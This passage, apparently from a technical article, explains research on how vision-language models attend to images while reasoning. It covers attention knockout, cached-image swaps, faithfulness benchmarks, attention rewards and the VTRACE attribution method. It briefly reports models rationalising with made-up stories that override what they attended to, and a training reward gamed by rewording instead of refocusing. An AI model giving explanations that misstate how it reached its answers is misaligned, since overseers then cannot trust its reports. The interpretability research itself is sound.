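Blocking the instruction as the model moved to the second task had an even clearer effect, cutting the share of cases in which LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered the puzzle from 83.9 to 0.2 per cent. Its fruit accuracy appeared to rise by 5.8 points, although it had already named the fruit by then. A difference of this size probably comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's scoring, so the small gains in the last row of the table mean little.

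Adjusting attention at particular points in an answer can also improve a model's accuracy. In another task, the model was given a photograph with a caption that misdescribed where one object was relative to another, and had to report both the relation shown and the relation described. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mostly to the caption throughout and got both right in 21.3 per cent of cases. Boosting attention about elevenfold, to the image when the model began stating the relation shown and to the caption when it began stating the relation described, raised this to 49.8 per cent. Boosting attention to the image at every token lowered it to 8.6 per cent.

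These responses were at most 128 tokens long and followed a set format. In longer reasoning, a model has more opportunity to describe the image in text and then reason from that description.

### Why attention to the image can fade

A model can keep using the content of an image without attending to the image tokens. The content may be in words it has already generated, or in the hidden states of earlier tokens, whose keys and values remain in the KV cache. Hai-Long Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy fell only slightly when they removed the image partway through a chain of reasoning and let the model finish.

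In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested when Qwen2.5-VL-32B still needs the image. In their main task, the image contains coloured shapes in four quadrants. The researchers first ask which quadrant contains the only red triangle and supply the correct reply, for example "lower_right". They then ask how many blue objects that quadrant contains. The answer is 0, 1 or 2, and the model may reason for up to 120 words. The supplied reply doesn't give the other objects' colours, so the model still has to get them from the image.

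The researchers used attention knockout to stop answer tokens after a chosen point from attending to the image in any head or layer. This tests whether the model needs to return to the image, but the existing cache is left intact, so the model can still use image information it stored earlier.

When the model answered a counting question without reasoning, blocking the answer tokens from attending to the image had no observed effect, while blocking the question tokens lowered accuracy. This is the indirect route that Neo and colleagues' experiments suggested. When the model reasoned first, blocking the answer tokens lowered accuracy, even though the question tokens could attend to the image. On a simpler counting task, the drop in accuracy after 32 tokens was about two-thirds of the drop after one token, and it was small after 64. On real photographs from the counting benchmark TallyQA, the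 drop had disappeared by token 32.

A fixed token number can fall before the relevant statement in one response and after it in another, so Osaka and colleagues also chose when to block the image based on what the model had written. Blocking the image just before the model named the first of the other objects' colours lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Blocking the image once the text contained enough to determine the count had no effect on accuracy. When the question tokens had no access to the image, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

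### Swapping the cached image

Blocking attention could cause errors simply by disrupting the model. To check this, Osaka and colleagues made a second version of the scene in which the objects in the relevant quadrant had different colours, so that the correct count was different. They then replaced the image tokens' cached keys and values in every layer with those from the second version, and kept all the text states from the original.

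If the model still needed the image, the swap should move its answer towards the new count. This happened when the swap was made before the model had written the colours. When the swap was made afterwards, there was no observed increase in answers that matched the new image. As a control, the researchers recoloured an object in a different quadrant, which changed accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The effect of the earlier swap was therefore a response to the image's content and not just damage from mixing two caches.

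An attention map from the later stage could still be bright over the quadrant even though the content of those image tokens no longer affected the model's answer. A bright map late in a response is therefore as hard to interpret as a dark one.

### In the text or in the hidden states?

The text alone can be enough for the model to answer. In one version of the experiment, the supplied first reply also listed the quadrant's objects with their colours ("a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square"), and blocking the image then barely reduced performance. Performance dropped again when a reply of the same length named the shapes but not their colours, so the colour information made the difference, not the extra text.

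The fixed-prefix experiment shows that hidden states matter too. The researchers saved the first 64 tokens of each response. Half of these responses came from runs in which the question tokens could attend to the image, and half from runs in which they could not. The researchers then made the model process the same tokens again, once with that access and once without, and blocked the image from token 65 onwards in both cases.

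| Question's access when the text was written | Question's access during the replay | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy with the image blocked from token 65 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 points |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| No | No | 69% | 33% | 36 points |

The written text is identical in each pair of rows, but the loss is larger when the question tokens had no access to the image. The hidden states must therefore have held useful information that was not in the text. The experiment does not show which tokens held it, because changing the question tokens' access also changes the states of the 64 tokens that follow. The 33 per cent accuracy in the last row is about what a model would get by always giving the same number. Of the 67 errors, 43 included the claim that the quadrant contained only the triangle.

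The results do not establish that writing down the colours ends the model's dependence on the image, because the two stages of a response also differ in how much time has passed, and the model's answer may already be determined when it writes the colours. The tests of stages and swaps cover one model on artificial scenes. In InternVL3-14B, the question's access to the image made a difference at the start of the answer but not later.

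### When the text contradicts the map

Attention maps and written reasoning should usually agree if both reflect the same process. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the maps and the reasoning disagree. Their benchmark has 3,000 pairs of photographs that are identical except for one to five edits, each of which changes an object's colour, moves it or removes it. The model has to compare the two images, so it can't easily guess the answer from general knowledge.

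Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, the model hardly attends to the changed region and guesses. In the other, it attends to the changed object but describes it wrongly, which resembles the pattern Liu and colleagues call "seeing but not believing". Lv and colleagues interpret the second failure as rationalisation, in which the model makes up a plausible story that overrides what it attended to. An attention map can't show whether this happened or whether the model read from the right patches but their vectors did not represent the object's colour clearly. Lv and colleagues give only individual examples of the two failures, so it is unclear how common each is.

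The benchmark's scores do not answer the question either. On pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V detected a change 92.5 per cent of the time but scored only 58.3 for the faithfulness of its reasoning. GPT-4o detected a change 82.0 per cent of the time and scored 39.3 for faithfulness. The faithfulness score measures how accurately the reasoning describes the actual differences between the images, and a model can give an accurate description after reaching its answer in some other way.

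In a separate test, each model had to say whether two images were the same and also whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0 per cent of easy pairs and 22.8 per cent of hard ones. Lv and colleagues take this as a sign that models guess when differences are hard to see, but seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs. A model that misses a difference may wrongly but consistently say that the images are the same.

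Lv and colleagues also report that attention to the image declines as Qwen2.5-VL reasons, and they attribute the first kind of failure to this decline. A decline is weak evidence on its own, because Osaka and colleagues' results show that a model can lose access to the image without harm once it has written down the information it needs. SAGE, a method that strengthens attention to the image when it falls, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's faithfulness score from 29.5 to 33.7. However, SAGE also weakens the feed-forward networks and changes how the model selects words, so the gain can't be attributed to attention alone.

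Reasoning models often write that they will check the image again. Among related experiments, Osaka and colleagues cite *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), in which Shi, Yang and colleagues change the image. The paper's subtitle describes visual re-examination as an illusion. When a standard LVLM "looks again", it can only attend again to the keys and values already in the cache, because the vision encoder doesn't run a second time. An attention map can show whether attention to the image rises after the model says it will check, but testing whether the model used the image information requires an image swap or an attention knockout.

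### Training the text and the attention to agree

Another approach is to reward the model when its attention falls on what it is writing about. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* does this with Self-Saliency, a training method for Qwen3-VL-8B. A separate model draws boxes around the objects mentioned in each reasoning step that describes the image. The score for the step is

φ = average attention inside the boxes / highest attention on any patch

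The attention comes from two heads in layer 22, chosen because their scores correlated best with correct answers. A model can raise φ by attending more to what it mentions, or by mentioning what it already attends to. Suppose the attention is 0.40 on the sky, the highest value, and 0.20 on the shirt. A step about the shirt has φ = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. If the model writes about the sky instead, φ is 1, although the attention has not changed.

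Training mostly had this second effect. The average response length fell from 230 to 150 tokens, and the steps referred to larger regions. To separate changes in attention from changes in wording, the researchers ran the models from before and after training on the same texts. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention inside the boxes was 46.2 per cent for both models. Averaged over all the heads in the layer, it rose from 61.2 to 62.1 per cent, a small increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

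The method improved the model slightly, with an average score of 64.3 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward. But a model's reasoning can agree well with its attention maps because the reasoning has adapted to the maps, so agreement does not show that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

### The bias towards the border

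The same researchers measured the bias towards the edge of the image in four LVLMs on 1,800 questions, averaging over all heads, layers and generated tokens. In the table, 1 means that an area's share of the attention equals its share of the image. The last row gives the same measure for boxes that people drew around the relevant parts of the images.

| Model | Outermost ring of patches | Rest of the image | Patch with the highest value |
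|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | Top left corner, 6.64 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | Bottom left corner, 2.29 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | Top right corner, 7.79 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | Top right corner, 3.86 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | Away from the border, 1.87 |

The corner patches are probably attention sinks, but the bias affects any average over a long response. Even when the model used a relevant object near the centre, the map for a whole chain of reasoning may be brightest in a corner. Subtracting a baseline made from other questions, one of the remedies for attention sinks, also reduces this bias.

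Self-Saliency might have worked simply by drawing attention away from the corners. To test this, the researchers replaced the boxes with a fixed rectangle in the centre of every image. The average score was 63.4, no better than without an attention reward.

### Tracing evidence through earlier words

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which adds up the direct route from an image patch to the answer and all the indirect routes through earlier words.

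VTRACE first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token. For every head and layer, it multiplies the attention weight by a measure of how well the earlier token's value vector, once multiplied by the head's output matrix, matches the overall change that attention makes to the later token. This resembles norm-weighted attention but also accounts for the vector's direction. VTRACE subtracts the average image vector from each image token's vector and the average text vector from each text token's vector, to keep only what is specific to that token. It then sets negative contributions to zero and averages over the layers.

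The results form a matrix W, which VTRACE scales so that its largest entry is about 1. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, a third factor gives those that pass through two, and so on. The sum over all routes is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets how much weight longer routes get. The table uses invented contributions and γ = 1 to trace a shirt patch to the final "yellow". The model has written "the man is wearing a yellow shirt" along the way.

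| Route from the shirt patch to the answer | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 0.02 |
| Through "wearing" | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Through the first "yellow" | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Through "wearing" and then the first "yellow" | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.07 |
| All routes | | 0.45 |

A wall patch with a direct contribution of 0.05 and no other route would outrank the shirt on a direct map, even though the shirt's total contribution is nine times as large. In a real example from Yuan and colleagues, the important evidence was an officer's cap. Its patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st when they followed only the strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all the routes.

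VTRACE also adjusts the balance between image and text, because text tokens would otherwise dominate the ranking. It masks the image, the text and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. Suppose the falls are 60, 100 and 120. The image's share is ½(60 + 120 − 100) = 40 and the text's is 80, so VTRACE scales the image scores until they make up a third of the total. This doesn't change how the image patches rank against each other.

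### How VTRACE compares with attention

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on Qwen3-VL-8B with six benchmarks. They removed or restored the highest-ranked tokens and measured the likelihood of the original response. The table shows averages over the benchmarks. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Image tokens only, insertion | Image tokens only, deletion | Image and text tokens, insertion | Image and text tokens, deletion |
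|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE also beat the other five methods in the comparison, but none of the seven was a plain attention map. Rollout is the closest, but it is a poor substitute because Shen found that it did worse than raw attention in deletion tests. A better indication comes from removing VTRACE's indirect routes, which lowered its insertion score from 0.631 to 0.578 for image tokens and from 0.610 to 0.470 for image and text tokens together. Direct contributions alone therefore miss a good deal of what supports a response.

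The test doesn't measure the routes that VTRACE is meant to trace. When the researchers remove image tokens, they keep the original reasoning text in place. The model can still copy the word "yellow" from that text, so the test can't show how much the image influences the final answer through that word. A method scores well mainly by finding the patches that help the model write the reasoning.

Averaging over layers also counts routes that information could not have taken. If a word's position receives the shirt's colour only in layer 20, a later token that attends to that position in layer 5 cannot pick up the colour, but VTRACE still multiplies the two contributions. Its scores are best used to rank which patches to check for evidence, and a knockout can then test the highest-ranked ones.

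Once it has the data, VTRACE takes about a quarter of a second to trace a whole response. However, it needs more data than most capture methods store, because it uses the attention rows and value vectors of every token, including the text of the prompt.

### What a sequence of maps can establish

A sequence of maps can show when the chosen heads attended to a region and whether they returned to it. It can't rule out that the model had information about the shirt before the first bright map, because the question tokens may already have carried it, or that the model still relied on the shirt after the maps went dark.

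The maps help users decide where to intervene. If attention to the shirt peaks as the model writes "the man is wearing a yellow shirt", a user can block the image just before that sentence in one run and just after it in another. If only the first block changes the answer, the model needed the image while writing that sentence. The user can then restore the image, change "yellow" to "green" in the model's sentence and let it continue. An answer of "green" would show that the later steps relied on the text. If the answer is still "yellow", the model may have read the colour from the image again or kept it in the question's hidden states. Blocking those routes as well would help to tell which.

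Even a sequence of attention maps that passes these tests does not show how the model draws conclusions from what it attends to. Lv and colleagues found that attention layers changed the hidden states by similar amounts in contradictory and consistent answers. The feed-forward networks, which process each position after attention, changed them much more in the contradictory answers. An error that arises in the feed-forward networks could therefore leave every attention map in the sequence looking normal.
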